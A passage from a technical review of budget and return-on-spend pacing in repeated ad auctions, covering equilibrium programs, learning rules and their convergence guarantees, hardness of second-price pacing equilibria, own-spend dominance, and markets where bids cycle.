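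To see what the cap does to the original program, attach a weight d_i ≥ 0 to it and take the dual again. If x_ij is bidder i's share of item j, the terms that involve bidder i's multiplier are

−B_i log β_i + β_i (Σ_j v_ij x_ij + d_i) − d_i/τ_i.

Write c_i for the sum in brackets. The expression is lowest at β_i = B_i/c_i, and substituting that value back gives the extended Eisenberg-Gale program, apart from constants:

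maximize Σ_i (B_i log c_i − d_i/τ_i)

subject to c_i = Σ_j v_ij x_ij + d_i, Σ_i x_ij ≤ 1, x_ij ≥ 0 and d_i ≥ 0.

The new term d_i/τ_i is the money that bidder i leaves unspent. The bidder pays β_i times the value it wins, for a total of β_i(c_i − d_i) = B_i − β_i d_i, so it leaves β_i d_i unspent. This equals d_i/τ_i because d_i can be positive only when the cap binds, so that β_i = 1/τ_i. Every bidder therefore either spends its whole budget or gets exactly its target return.

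In the two-bidder market, B gets 4 units of value per dollar without a target. If B sets a target of 5, its multiplier can be at most 1/5, and its bid for item 2 falls from 0.5 to 0.4. B still wins the item, because A bids 0.167, and has 0.1 dollars of its budget left. A's multiplier stays at 1/6, and the seller's revenue drops from 1 to 0.9.

When every target is 1, the extended program is the same as the one for bidders who value unspent money. Other targets reduce to this case if we divide each bidder's values by its target. *No-Regret Algorithms in non-Truthful Auctions with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao, 2024) uses the same rescaling. The equilibrium prices are therefore those of a first-price pacing equilibrium for the rescaled values, although the two kinds of bidder have different aims. Bidders who value unspent money stop at the cap because a higher bid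 would lose money, while bidders with return-on-spend targets stop there because a higher bid would violate the target.

These prices can yield much less revenue than the budgets and targets allow. Suppose two bidders each have a budget of 1 and a target of 1. The first values the two items at 1 and 10, and the second values them at 0 and 0.9. In equilibrium, the first bidder has a multiplier of 1/11 and bids 0.909 for the second item, just above the second bidder's bid of 0.9. The first bidder wins both items for a total of 1. A planner who could set any payments would sell the first item to the first bidder for 1 and the second item to the second bidder for 0.9, collecting 1.9.

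Liu, Shen and Wang prove that the planner's revenue is at most twice the equilibrium revenue. Bidders who exhaust their budgets in equilibrium already pay all they can, so the planner cannot collect more from them than the equilibrium revenue. The other bidders have multipliers of 1/τ_i, so none of them could pay more for an item than its equilibrium price. The planner's revenue from them is therefore also at most the equilibrium revenue.

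### The learning rule and its guarantees

With B_i now standing for the per-auction budget and ū_i(t) for the average value won over the first t auctions, the next multiplier is

β_i(t+1) = min(1/τ_i, B_i/ū_i(t)).

This is PACE with an upper limit of 1/τ_i, which is also where each bidder starts. The paper adds a lower limit based on the largest possible value of an item, but this limit never changes the result because the average value won cannot exceed the largest value. A bidder can therefore follow the rule without knowing the largest possible value, even though the proof uses a bound on values.

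If B has a target of 5 and a per-auction budget of 0.25, it wins an item worth 2 in about half the auctions. Its average value won per auction settles near 1, which would give a multiplier of 0.25, but the cap limits it to 0.2.

The rule meets the target in every run, not just on average. A winner pays its multiplier times its value v, which is at most v/τ_i, so each purchase meets the target by itself.

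According to Liu, Shen and Wang, each multiplier is within order √(log m / m) of its equilibrium level after m auctions. Each bidder's total value won and the seller's total revenue fall short of equilibrium by at most order √(m log m). For a million auctions, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 0.004 for each multiplier and 3,700 for each total, or 0.0037 per auction. The paper contains no simulations, so the actual speed of convergence is unknown.

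The bound on multipliers is proved as it is for PACE, by using strong convexity to turn logarithmic regret into a bound on distance. The second derivative of a bidder's term is B_i/β_i², and since β_i cannot exceed 1/τ_i, it is at least B_i τ_i². A higher target therefore raises a bidder's guaranteed curvature, and a target of 5 gives 25 times as much as a target of 1. However, the bound depends on the bidder with the least guaranteed curvature.

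One step of the proof needs repair. Liu, Shen and Wang drop the regret term from the distance bound, which is valid only if the regret is not negative. With independent draws from one distribution, the regret is nonnegative on average, so the bound holds for the mean-square error. The paper states the bound for every individual run, which this argument does not establish.

Because of the rescaling, the multiplier result follows almost directly from what Gao and colleagues proved for bidders who value unspent money. The bound on value won required a new argument, because an accurate multiplier guarantees an accurate average value won only for a bidder who spends its whole budget. For a bidder whose multiplier is at its cap, the budget divided by the multiplier includes unspent money as well as the value won.

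Liu, Shen and Wang instead count the auctions that go to the wrong bidder. After j auctions, every bid is within ε_j of its equilibrium level, where ε_j is of order √(log j / j). The wrong bidder can win the next auction only if its equilibrium bid is within 2ε_j of the rightful winner's. If values are spread out enough, the chance of this is proportional to ε_j. Adding these chances over all m auctions gives an expected count of order √(m log m).

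### Spending can exceed the budget

The paper does not show that bidders stay within budget. Like PACE, the rule does not take payments into account, and it does not tell a bidder to stop when its budget runs out. The appendix bounds the value won and the seller's revenue but not any bidder's total spending. This gap is odd because the paper's model gives a bidder a payoff of minus infinity if it exceeds its budget.

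This hardly matters for a bidder at its cap with money to spare, such as B, which has a target of 5 and spends about 0.2 per auction out of a budget of 0.25. But a bidder that exhausts its budget in equilibrium, such as A, has no margin, and chance alone puts it over budget in roughly half of all runs.

A single bidder can meet both its budget and its return-on-spend target exactly if it keeps track of its spending and returns. The algorithm of Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao stops bidding once its remaining money might not cover the next payment. It also tracks how far it is above its target, and when that surplus gets small, it switches to a second method whose purchases can only add to the surplus. The guarantee covers one bidder facing rival bids drawn from a fixed distribution. It is unknown whether a market of such bidders would reach market-clearing prices.

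### What the other assumptions do

Liu, Shen and Wang assume that each bidder's values come independently from a continuous distribution, in order to remove ties so that no one has to ration items during the auctions. Ties then have probability zero if the multipliers are fixed in advance. A planner who computes multipliers from the realized values would usually still have to split a few items. For example, with one item and two bidders who exhaust their budgets, both bids equal the sum of the budgets, whatever the values are. But with continuous values there are always fewer split items than bidders, so the effect of splitting per auction disappears in a long series.

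The bound on value won also requires a limit on how tightly values cluster, since even continuous values can be so concentrated that near ties are common. The assumption that bidders' values are independent is less realistic, because a user who is likely to buy is probably valuable to many advertisers. The bound should still hold with some correlation, as long as a rival's value remains uncertain once the winner's value is known. But if two bidders with the same target always had identical values, they could tie in every auction, as in the first example. The multiplier bound doesn't require any of these assumptions, because the optimization method works whichever tied bidder wins.

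The paper also assumes that no bidder could buy every item within its budget and target. It uses this assumption in arguing that every modified equilibrium solves the convex program. The counterexample with prices of 0.4 and 0.6 shows that the assumption isn't enough, because neither bidder there can afford both items. The learning proof does not use the assumption.

The theorem applies only if each advertiser's total budget grows in proportion to the number of auctions, with a fixed minimum per auction. It therefore doesn't cover an advertiser who can afford only a few wins, however many auctions are held. As with PACE, one advertiser's small per-auction budget also weakens the bound for everyone.

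In the paper's model, the platform knows every bidder's values, but budgets and targets are private. A planner needs all the bidders' values to solve the program, while the learning rule only requires each bidder to know its own value before bidding. Errors in those values matter more under a target than under a budget alone, because a bidder at its cap cannot offset them with a lower multiplier. If such a bidder has a target of 2 and overstates all its values by 10%, it gets about 1.82 units of value per dollar.

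All bidders must also follow the learning rule. The paper separately proves that bidders cannot gain by misreporting budgets or targets to a platform that computes the equilibrium, but this does not establish whether they would gain by abandoning the learning rule.

### Why the comparison with a single learner is misleading

Liu, Shen and Wang present their √m rate, ignoring logarithms, as an improvement on the m^(3/4) regret of earlier algorithms that also use only win-or-loss feedback. But the earlier bounds apply to a different problem. Both Deng and colleagues and Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao study a single bidder whose highest rival bid in each auction is drawn from a fixed distribution that the bidder has to learn. Their guarantees hold for a wide range of distributions.

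Learning how often each bid wins accounts for much of the regret. The algorithm of Deng and colleagues first tests about m^(1/4) different bids, using each one about √m times to estimate how often it wins. In a series of a million auctions, this testing takes up about 32,000. The algorithm then bids as if the estimates were correct, with a small safety margin. If the bidder can see the highest rival bid after every auction, it doesn't need the testing phase, and regret falls to order √m. In both cases, the bidder may miss its target by an amount of the same order as the regret.

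*Online Learning under Budget and ROI Constraints via Weak Adaptivity* (2023) covers a simpler version with finitely many possible values and bids.

No algorithm can achieve regret of order √m in the general single-bidder problem if it learns only whether it won each auction. Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao prove that regret must be at least of order m^(2/3) for some distribution of rival bids, even if the bidder values every item at 1, has a budget of 0.25 per auction and has no return target. In their construction, many pairs of bids are almost equally good when the bidder alternates between them. One bid is slightly better than the rest, and the bidder has to try worse bids in many auctions to find it.

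The new rule avoids this limit because it has an easier benchmark and more cooperative rivals. Each bidder's loss is relative to the value won at the equilibrium multipliers. The single-bidder papers compare with much more flexible strategies. Deng and colleagues use the best strategy of any kind, including random ones, and Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao use the best function from values to bids that has no sudden jumps.

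An example from Aggarwal, Fikioris and Zhao shows how large the difference can be. A bidder has a per-auction budget of 0.5, its items are worth 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and the highest rival bid is always 0.5. Bidding 0.5 every time wins every auction, uses exactly the budget and brings an average value of 0.75. No single multiplier can do this. Under the rule of Liu, Shen and Wang with a target of 1, the multiplier would approach 1, and the bidder would spend its whole budget buying the better items at a price of 1, twice what it needed to pay. Its average value would be only 0.5, and its regret against the stronger benchmark would grow in proportion to the number of auctions.

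Capping every bid at v/τ_i guarantees the target but can also reduce the value a bidder wins. In an example from Deng and colleagues, every item is worth 0.5, the target is 1, and the highest rival bid is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A bidder that never bids above 0.5 can win only half the auctions, paying nothing if it bids 0, and its value averages 0.25 per auction. If it instead bids 1 in a third of the auctions and 0 in the rest, it wins two thirds of them and averages 1/3. It overpays when it bids 1, but the free items offset this, so its total value still equals its total payment.

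## Second-price auctions: when convergence holds and when it fails

The convergence proofs for first-price auctions don't apply to second-price auctions, where a rival's higher bids can raise the price of items that a bidder still wins. Some second-price markets have several equilibria, and simple learning rules can move bids away from one of them.

*Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2017) defined the second-price pacing equilibrium. As in the first-price version, no bidder exceeds their budget, and only bidders who exhaust their budgets bid below value. However, winners pay the second-highest bid. Tied bidders may share an item, and their shares are part of the equilibrium. Every market with finitely many items has at least one such equilibrium.

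How tied bidders share an item matters because a fixed tie-breaking rule can leave a market with no equilibrium. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* gives an example in which one bidder values an item at 1 and has no budget limit, while another values it at 10 and has a budget of 0.25. In equilibrium, the second bidder bids exactly 1 and takes a quarter of the item. If the auction split ties evenly, the second bidder would pay 0.5 at that bid, which is over its budget, and any lower bid would win nothing and leave the budget unspent.

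### Three equilibria in one small market

In the earlier two-bidder market, A values the two items at 3 and 1, B values them at 1 and 2, and each has a budget of 0.5. This market has a single equilibrium with first-price auctions, in which both items cost 0.5, but three equilibria with second-price auctions.

| A's multiplier | B's multiplier | Price of item 1 | Price of item 2 | A gets | B gets |
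|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Item 1 | Item 2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Item 1 and 1/4 of item 2 | 3/4 of item 2 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 of item 1 | Item 2 and 1/3 of item 1 |

When A's multiplier is 2/3 and B's is 1/3, A bids 2 for item 1 and wins it, paying B's bid of 1/3. Both bid 2/3 for item 2. A has 1/6 left, which buys a quarter of item 2, and B spends its whole budget on the rest. A gets a value of 3.25 in this equilibrium, compared with 3 when the multipliers are equal and 2 when B's is higher.

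The seller collects 1 in all three cases, because both bidders always spend their entire budgets. In other markets, revenue can depend heavily on which equilibrium is reached. Conitzer and colleagues construct an example with three bidders and four items where revenue is 102 in one equilibrium and 3 in another. Almost all of the difference comes from one item that a bidder with a budget of 100 always wins. In the first equilibrium, the runner-up bids its full value of 100 for that item. In the second, its multiplier is 0.01, so it bids 1. Such cases seem to be unusual, since very few of the small random markets in the paper's experiments had more than one equilibrium.

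Conitzer and colleagues prove that every second-price pacing equilibrium clears the market, provided that bidders take the supply limit into account. If bidder A ignored the limit when item 1 costs 1/3, it would spend its whole budget on 1.5 units, which is more than the supply. The converse requires adding a bidder with unlimited money who bids exactly the price of each item and wins nothing. Any prices that clear the market in this sense then become a pacing equilibrium.

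This small market therefore has more than one set of market-clearing prices, even with every value and budget fixed. The price of item 1 could be 1/3, 1/2 or 3/4.

### How learning moves bids away from an equilibrium

Near the equilibrium with equal multipliers, A wins item 1 by a wide margin and pays B's bid, which equals B's multiplier because B values item 1 at 1. B likewise wins item 2 and pays A's multiplier. Each bidder's spending therefore depends only on the other's multiplier.

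Suppose each round sells one unit of each item, and afterwards each bidder changes its multiplier by a tenth of the gap between its budget and its payment. A's multiplier starts at 0.51 and B's at 0.49. A pays 0.49, which is under budget, so it raises its multiplier to 0.511. B pays 0.51, which is over budget, so it lowers its multiplier to 0.489. The gap between the multipliers has grown from 0.02 to 0.022, and it keeps growing by 10% per round. A's increase does not raise A's own payment, but it makes item 2 more expensive for B. B then cuts its bids, which makes item 1 cheaper for A, and A raises its bids again.

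After about 30 rounds, the multipliers are close to 2/3 and 1/3, and A's bid for item 2 overtakes B's. A now wins both items and pays about 1, so it lowers its multiplier while B raises its own. From then on, the multipliers stay near these values. A wins item 2 in about a quarter of rounds, which matches its share in the equilibrium at these values. If B starts slightly higher, the bids move to the equilibrium with multipliers of 1/4 and 3/4.

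Two bidders who start with equal multipliers would reach 1/2 and 1/2. But if items arrive one at a time, the first sale changes the multipliers by different amounts, and the gap starts to grow. Learning leads to market-clearing prices here, in the weaker sense, but the starting point and chance determine which ones.

Bidders who jump straight to their best multiplier may never settle, even when the market has an equilibrium. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with three bidders and six items. Bidder 2 starts out over budget and cuts its multiplier to about 0.2, so it wins only its most valuable item. Bidder 1 then wins an item it had been losing to bidder 2, which puts it over budget, so it cuts its multiplier to about 0.49. Bidder 1's bid sets the price of bidder 2's remaining item, so that price falls from 1,300 to about 634. Bidder 2 can now afford to bid its full values again. Bidder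 1 then stops winning the extra item and also returns to full bids, and the cycle restarts.

An online companion to *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* reports simulations of the same process in 50 random markets. The multipliers settled into small oscillations in fewer than ten rounds, but the bidder with the most to gain in each market was still missing 7.5% to 12% of its attainable gain on average. The simulation broke ties at random, so part of this loss may come from items that bidders would share in equilibrium.

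### No fast method for every market

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The best-known PPAD-hard problem is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, and researchers have found no fast method for it after decades of work.

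Finding a second-price pacing equilibrium is also PPAD-hard. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* proved this for approximate equilibria whose permitted error shrinks as the number of bidders grows. Later papers allow a constant error γ. Every bidder must still stay within budget, and any bidder who spends less than a fraction 1 − γ of its budget must have a multiplier of 1. *Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (Chen and Li, 2025) proved hardness for every γ below 1/3, and *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (Liu, 2026) extended this to every constant γ below 1. The problem is therefore hard even if bidders may bid below their values while leaving 99% of their budgets unspent. At γ = 1 it is trivial because everyone can bid zero.

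Liu's proof builds a market that behaves like a logic circuit. Each point in the circuit is a bidder, whose multiplier represents 1 if high and 0 if low. To make bidder 2's multiplier the opposite of bidder 1's, the market includes items that bidder 2 values far more than bidder 1 does. Bidder 2 usually wins these items and pays bidder 1's bids. If bidder 1's multiplier is high, those prices would put bidder 2 over budget, so bidder 2's multiplier has to be low. If bidder 1's multiplier is low, bidder 2 has money to spare and must bid its full values. Other combinations of items and budgets form the rest of the circuit. Any approximate equilibrium gives a consistent setting of the whole circuit, which is PPAD-hard to find. At most two bidders are interested in each item in the construction.

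This limits what learning can achieve, because anyone can simulate learning bidders on a computer. If an easily computed learning rule came close to equilibrium in every second-price market within a moderate number of rounds, running the simulation would quickly solve every problem in PPAD. Borgs and colleagues had conjectured that their rule of small daily bid changes, with random perturbations, converges in second-price auctions as it does in first-price ones. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* shows that, unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved quickly, any such convergence must be slow in some markets, and even a planner with complete information could not quickly find an approximate equilibrium in every market.

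The result concerns worst cases, so bidding could still converge in every market, though slowly in some, and converge quickly in most. Liu also notes that exact equilibria can be computed in polynomial time when the number of bidders is fixed. The same holds when the number of item types is fixed, the case Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) study in *Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions with Few Goods*.

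A market can also allocate items reasonably well without converging. In *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022) study bidders who all adjust their multipliers according to the gap between spending and budget. They prove that liquid welfare, the total value bidders win with each bidder's value capped at their budget, is at least half the maximum any allocation could achieve in expectation. The guarantee covers first-price and second-price auctions and allows any correlation between bidders' values, but it does not establish that prices clear the market.

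### Convergence under strong monotonicity

Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, proved that a payment-based rule converges in second-price auctions under a strong assumption. Each bidder bids v/(1 + μ), where v is the item's value and μ is its estimate of the extra gain from one more dollar. After each auction, it updates

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + ε(z − ρ),

where z is what it just paid, ρ is its per-auction budget and ε is a small step size. It keeps μ between 0 and a fixed upper limit and never bids more than its remaining money. Overspending thus raises μ and lowers the next bids.

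The assumption, called strong monotonicity, concerns each bidder's expected payment G_i(μ), which depends on everyone's μ. There must be some λ > 0 such that, for any two sets of numbers μ and μ′,

Σ_i (μ_i − μ′_i)(G_i(μ′) − G_i(μ)) ≥ λ Σ_i (μ_i − μ′_i)².

In other words, bidders who raise their own μ must on balance spend less, even after accounting for what everyone else does. The two-bidder market violates this condition near its equal-multiplier equilibrium. If A lowers its μ slightly and B raises its own by the same amount, A spends less and B spends more, so both terms on the left are negative.

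The rule converges when every bidder uses it with suitable step sizes, provided that strong monotonicity holds and that values are independent across bidders and auctions and have continuous distributions. As the series of auctions gets longer, the distance between the bidders' μ values and their equilibrium levels, averaged over the series, approaches zero. This is stronger than convergence of average bids, because it requires bids to be close to equilibrium in most auctions.

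Balseiro and Gur also proved an approximate Nash result for large markets in which any two bidders rarely meet. As the numbers of auctions and competitors grow, a bidder's gain from switching to any other strategy becomes negligible, even if the bidder has complete information about the market.

*The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* argues that independent values and strong monotonicity are both unlikely in practice. Independence alone does not guarantee a single equilibrium when values are discrete. The companion to the paper by Conitzer and colleagues gives an example with two bidders who each value every item at 40 or 4 with equal probability and have budgets per item of 1.2 and 1. In one equilibrium, both multipliers are about 0.17, and in another they are 1 and 0.1.

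### Price, displacement and own-spend dominance

Afiouni and Kroer give a condition for convergence that has a more direct economic meaning. In their main model, the market contains a continuum of items, so no single item matters and spending changes smoothly with bids. When a rival raises all its bids slightly, two things happen to a bidder's spending:

- The price effect raises it, because the bidder pays more for items on which that rival is the runner-up.
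- The displacement effect lowers it, because the bidder loses some items that it was narrowly winning.

Let S_i be bidder i's spending, and let P_ik be the part spent on items where rival k sets the price. Let D_ik be the rate at which bidder i loses spending as rival k overtakes it in close contests. If rival k raises its bids by 1%, S_i changes by about 1% of (P_ik − D_ik). If bidder i raises its own bids by 1%, it pays the same for the items it already wins but also wins some that it was narrowly losing, so S_i rises by about 1% of Σ_k D_ik.

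Own-spend dominance means that a bidder's own multiplier affects its spending more than all its rivals' multipliers do together:

Σ_k D_ik > Σ_k |P_ik − D_ik|.

Suppose a bidder spends $100 a day and has two rivals.

| | Spending priced by this rival | Displacement | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival 1 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Rival 2 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The bidder spends 60 cents more if it raises its own bids by 1%, and 40 cents more if both rivals raise theirs by 1%, so own-spend dominance holds.

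There is a simpler way to check the condition. Since every payment rises by 1% if everyone bids 1% more, a bidder's own effect and all its rivals' effects must add up to S_i. It follows that

Σ_k D_ik − Σ_k |P_ik − D_ik| = S_i − 2 Σ_k max(P_ik − D_ik, 0).

So own-spend dominance holds exactly when the price effects remaining after displacement total less than half of the bidder's spending. In the table, they total 40 and half of the bidder's spending is 50, so it holds.

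In the two-bidder market with equal multipliers, a small increase in B's bids raises A's payment, and A loses no items that would offset the increase. A small change in A's own bids does not affect A's spending. Afiouni and Kroer warn that real bids may become unstable in similar conditions, where an advertiser wins by a large margin and much weaker competitors set the prices.

In first-price auctions, own-spend dominance holds automatically for any bidder who spends something. A rival k's higher bids affect bidder i's spending only by displacing it, at a rate of −D_ik. Raising bidder i's own multiplier displaces rivals and also raises its payments for everything it already wins, so its spending changes at a rate of S_i + Σ_k D_ik. This exceeds the combined size of its rivals' effects by exactly S_i.

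### Three ways to reach equilibrium

Afiouni and Kroer prove that own-spend dominance leads to a single equilibrium and to convergence under three ways of adjusting bids. They require a margin γ > 0, meaning that the combined effect of the rivals is at most 1 − γ times the bidder's own effect. They measure errors in the logarithms of the multipliers, so an error of 0.01 means that a multiplier is about 1% off.

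The first theorem covers best responses, in which each bidder sets the highest multiplier that keeps it within budget, given its rivals' current multipliers. If all the rivals change their multipliers by at most 1%, the bidder can keep its spending at its budget by changing its own multiplier by at most 1% times the ratio of the rivals' combined effect on its spending to its own effect. In the $100 example, that ratio is 40/60, so the change is at most about 0.67%. If the same ratio held for every bidder throughout, the largest error would fall by at least a third every round, and an initial error of 10% would fall below 1% within six rounds. The bidders also converge if they update at different times, using outdated information about one another.

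This theorem requires own-spend dominance for a bidder only at multipliers where that bidder spends exactly its budget. The bidder must still find its best multiplier, and it can do so from its own past results only if its rivals' bids stay fixed while it searches.

The second theorem concerns bidders who adjust gradually. After each round, bidder i changes the logarithm of its multiplier by η_i(B_i − S_i), where B_i is its budget, S_i is its expected spending and η_i is a small step size. Its multiplier stays between B_i/V_i and 1, where V_i is the bidder's total value for all items. If the budget exceeds that total value, the multiplier is always 1. No equilibrium multiplier is below B_i/V_i, because a bidder with such a low multiplier could not spend its whole budget. If the step sizes are small enough, the largest error again shrinks by a constant factor in each round.

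The third theorem replaces expected spending with actual payments. Items arrive independently from one distribution, and each bidder updates after every auction using only its per-auction budget and what it just paid. The step size must shrink, but slowly enough that the sum of the step sizes is unbounded, as when it is proportional to 1/t after t auctions. The multipliers then converge to the equilibrium with probability 1, which is last-iterate convergence from own-auction feedback. Unlike the theorems for PACE in first-price auctions, this one gives no convergence rate.

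The second and third theorems require own-spend dominance at every permitted combination of multipliers, because gradual adjustment passes through points where bidders are well over or under budget.

For first-price auctions, the best-response theorem applies with no further condition on competition. In the continuum model, best responses converge geometrically to the unique first-price pacing equilibrium from every starting point. This is a second explanation of why first-price markets converge, and it doesn't use the Eisenberg-Gale program. "Best response" here still means the highest multiplier a bidder can afford, which may not be the most profitable one.

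### How close the competition must be

Afiouni and Kroer use a logit model, in which winning probabilities follow a simple formula, to express own-spend dominance in terms of market shares. The market has several types of items, such as ad slots shown to different audiences. A bidder's value for an item is a typical value for that type multiplied by a random factor that differs across bidders and items. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, controls how widely the random factor varies.

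In this model, the ratio of the price effect to the displacement effect on a given item type is the same for every rival. It depends only on σ and on the bidder's win share w, the fraction of items of that type that it wins. For σ = 1/2, the ratio is

(1/√(1 − w) − 1)/w.

| Win share | Displacement as a percentage of the price effect |
|---|---|
| 20% | 169% |
| 50% | 121% |
| 61.8% | 100% |
| 80% | 65% |
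| 86.6% | 50% |
| 95% | 27% |

A bidder with a larger share wins by wider margins, so higher rival bids mostly raise its prices without taking its items. The table leads to two simple tests for σ = 1/2, and passing either one is enough:

- The bidder's win share is below 86.6% on every item type it spends money on.
- More than half of its spending is on item types where its win share is at most 61.8%.

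The first test works because, when it is met, displacement cancels more than half of every price effect. When the second test is met, displacement cancels the entire price effect on types that make up most of the bidder's spending, so less than half of the total effect can remain, regardless of the other types.

One strong rival on each item type is enough to pass the first test. If σ = 1/2 and some rival's average bid is at least half the bidder's own, the bidder wins at most 80% of the items of that type. Many weaker rivals can have the same effect, but a large number of bidders doesn't help if few of them want the same items.

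Both tests apply to a single set of multipliers, but the convergence theorems require dominance over a whole range. Dominance holds throughout the range if every bidder's win share on every item type stays below 86.6% at all permitted multipliers. A bidder's win share is highest when it bids its full values and all its rivals are at their lower limits. If no bidder wins more than 80% of any item type even in that case, all three theorems apply, and best responses cut the largest error by at least 45% per round.

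This requirement can fail in markets that look very competitive. Suppose ten bidders with identically distributed values compete for one item type, σ is 1/2, and in equilibrium they all exhaust their budgets with a multiplier of 0.5. Each wins 10% of the items, far below the threshold. But the lower limits on their multipliers are about 0.077, and if nine of them used that multiplier while the tenth bid its full values, the tenth would win about 95%, so the condition for the second and third theorems fails. It would hold only if budgets were large enough for an equilibrium multiplier above about 0.85. The bids may still converge, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The bidders could also limit themselves to a narrower range of multipliers, but they would need to know roughly where the equilibrium lies.

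Nobody has yet shown that real markets satisfy own-spend dominance. Afiouni and Kroer derive the thresholds from the logit model and report no measurements. They suggest that platforms could estimate both effects from the two highest bids in each auction and the gaps between them. Their results may explain why budget pacing seems to work in practice despite the hardness results, but testing this explanation would require this bid data. Liu cites another positive result from 2026, in which Chen, Morgenstern and Yang obtain convergence when the distributions of values are sufficiently spread out.

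### Markets with finitely many items

With finitely many items, own-spend dominance fails at almost every set of multipliers, even in competitive markets. A small change in a bidder's multiplier usually changes none of the winners, so the bidder's own spending stays the same until one bid overtakes another, and then it jumps. If the market has many items, each jump is small, and spending closely follows the smooth curve of the continuum model.

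Afiouni and Kroer use this closeness to extend their best-response theorem. Suppose that for all relevant multipliers, spending per item in the finite market is within ε of spending in a continuum market that satisfies own-spend dominance, and that each bidder's spending in the continuum market, when near its budget, changes with its own multiplier at a rate of at least J. Then a best response in the finite market differs from its continuum counterpart by at most ε/J. Each round multiplies the existing error by 1 − γ and adds at most ε/J, so the total error is eventually at most about ε/(Jγ).

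The resulting bids may put some bidders slightly over budget. The last step corrects this by dividing all multipliers by the same number, which leaves the winners unchanged and lowers every payment in proportion. The result is an approximate equilibrium in which everyone stays within budget. But this correction requires knowing which bidder overspent by the largest percentage, so independent bidders could not make it without help from the platform.

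If the finite market consists of m items drawn at random from the continuum market, and values have an upper limit, ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m. The bound on ε is small only in very large markets. With ten bidders and a 95% probability, ε is at most about 10% of the largest possible value for a million items, and about 0.4% for a billion. In its current form, the bound does not cover the logit model, because values in that model have no upper limit.

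The theorem is consistent with the PPAD-hardness results because it covers only finite markets that closely resemble a continuum market with own-spend dominance. In these markets, the approximate equilibrium can be found in a moderate number of best-response rounds, even if the continuum market is unknown. Any hardness proof for small approximation errors must therefore use at least some markets outside this class, unless every PPAD problem can be solved quickly.

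## Markets in which bids never settle

The hardness results for second-price auctions show that bids cannot reach equilibrium quickly in every market, but they don't show what the bids do instead. The clearest answers are for bidders with return-on-spend targets and no budgets. In *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) built markets of such bidders in which bids circle forever. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* goes further by building markets in which bids behave like a known chaotic system.

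### How a bidder with a target adjusts

As before, each bidder's values are divided by its target, so its total payment can be at most the total rescaled value of the items it wins. Its surplus, U_i, is that total value minus its payment. In a second-price auction, a bidder who bids its rescaled values usually has some surplus, because it pays less than its bids. It can use that surplus to buy items that cost more than their rescaled values.

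In an example from Paes Leme and colleagues, a bidder who bids its values wins two items worth 8 in total and pays 7. If it bids 7/6 of its values, it also wins an item worth 7 at a price of 8, which brings both its total value and its total payment to 15. Bidders in these markets therefore multiply their values by 1 or more when they bid.

Each bidder raises its multiplier m_i when it has a surplus and lowers it when it has overpaid, at a rate equal to the surplus:

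dm_i/dt = U_i(m).

Integrating this over a period of length T shows that the average surplus equals (m_i(T) − m_i(0))/T. If the multiplier stays bounded, any average shortfall shrinks like 1/T, so the bidder meets its target on average even if the bids never settle.

### Two bidders settle, but three can circle

Suppose bidder 1 values two items at 2 and 1, and bidder 2 values them at 1 and 2. While each wins its preferred item, it pays a price equal to the other's multiplier, so bidder 1's surplus is 2 − m_2 and bidder 2's is 2 − m_1. Both surpluses are zero when both multipliers are 2. But if m_1 is 2.1 and m_2 is 1.9, bidder 1 has a surplus and raises its bids, while bidder 2 has a deficit and lowers its bids. The gap widens, much as it did in the earlier market with budgets. Eventually, one bidder's multiplier is 1 and the other's is at least 2. The bidder with the higher multiplier wins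 both items for 3, which is their total value to it.

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two bidders' bids always settle, for any number of items, if spending changes smoothly with bids and the multipliers stay bounded. The two multipliers trace a curve in a plane, and such curves cannot cross, so a bounded path that never settles would have to approach a loop or a chain of paths between equilibria. Neither is possible here, because a bidder who raises its multiplier above 1 adds only items that cost more than they are worth, which lowers its surplus. Any region of starting points therefore shrinks in area as the bids move, whereas the region inside a closed loop would have to keep its area.

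This argument fails with three bidders, since curves in three dimensions can pass around one another. Paes Leme and colleagues give an example that works like rock-paper-scissors:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's value | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bidder 2's value | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bidder 3's value | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each bidder wins the item it values at 2 and pays a price set by one rival. If bidder 1 raises its bids, bidder 2 pays more and has to cut its own bids. Bidder 3 then pays less and raises its bids, which makes item 1 more expensive, so bidder 1 has to cut its bids. The market has an equilibrium in which every bidder uses a multiplier of 2, but bids that start nearby spiral away from it.

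To avoid ties, the paper's simulations replace the fixed values with random ones whose averages have the same two-to-one ratio. The multipliers reached the same repeating cycle from each of three random starting points.

In larger rings with an even number of bidders, high and low multipliers can alternate around the ring, and the simulated bids settle into one of the two alternating patterns. With an odd number, the multipliers cannot alternate all the way around the ring, and the simulated bids keep cycling. Paes Leme and colleagues also linked three rings of three bidders each. The nine multipliers then moved quasi-periodically, combining cycles whose periods have an irrational ratio. Such a path never repeats exactly, but it is orderly and fairly predictable.

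### Building a market that repeats

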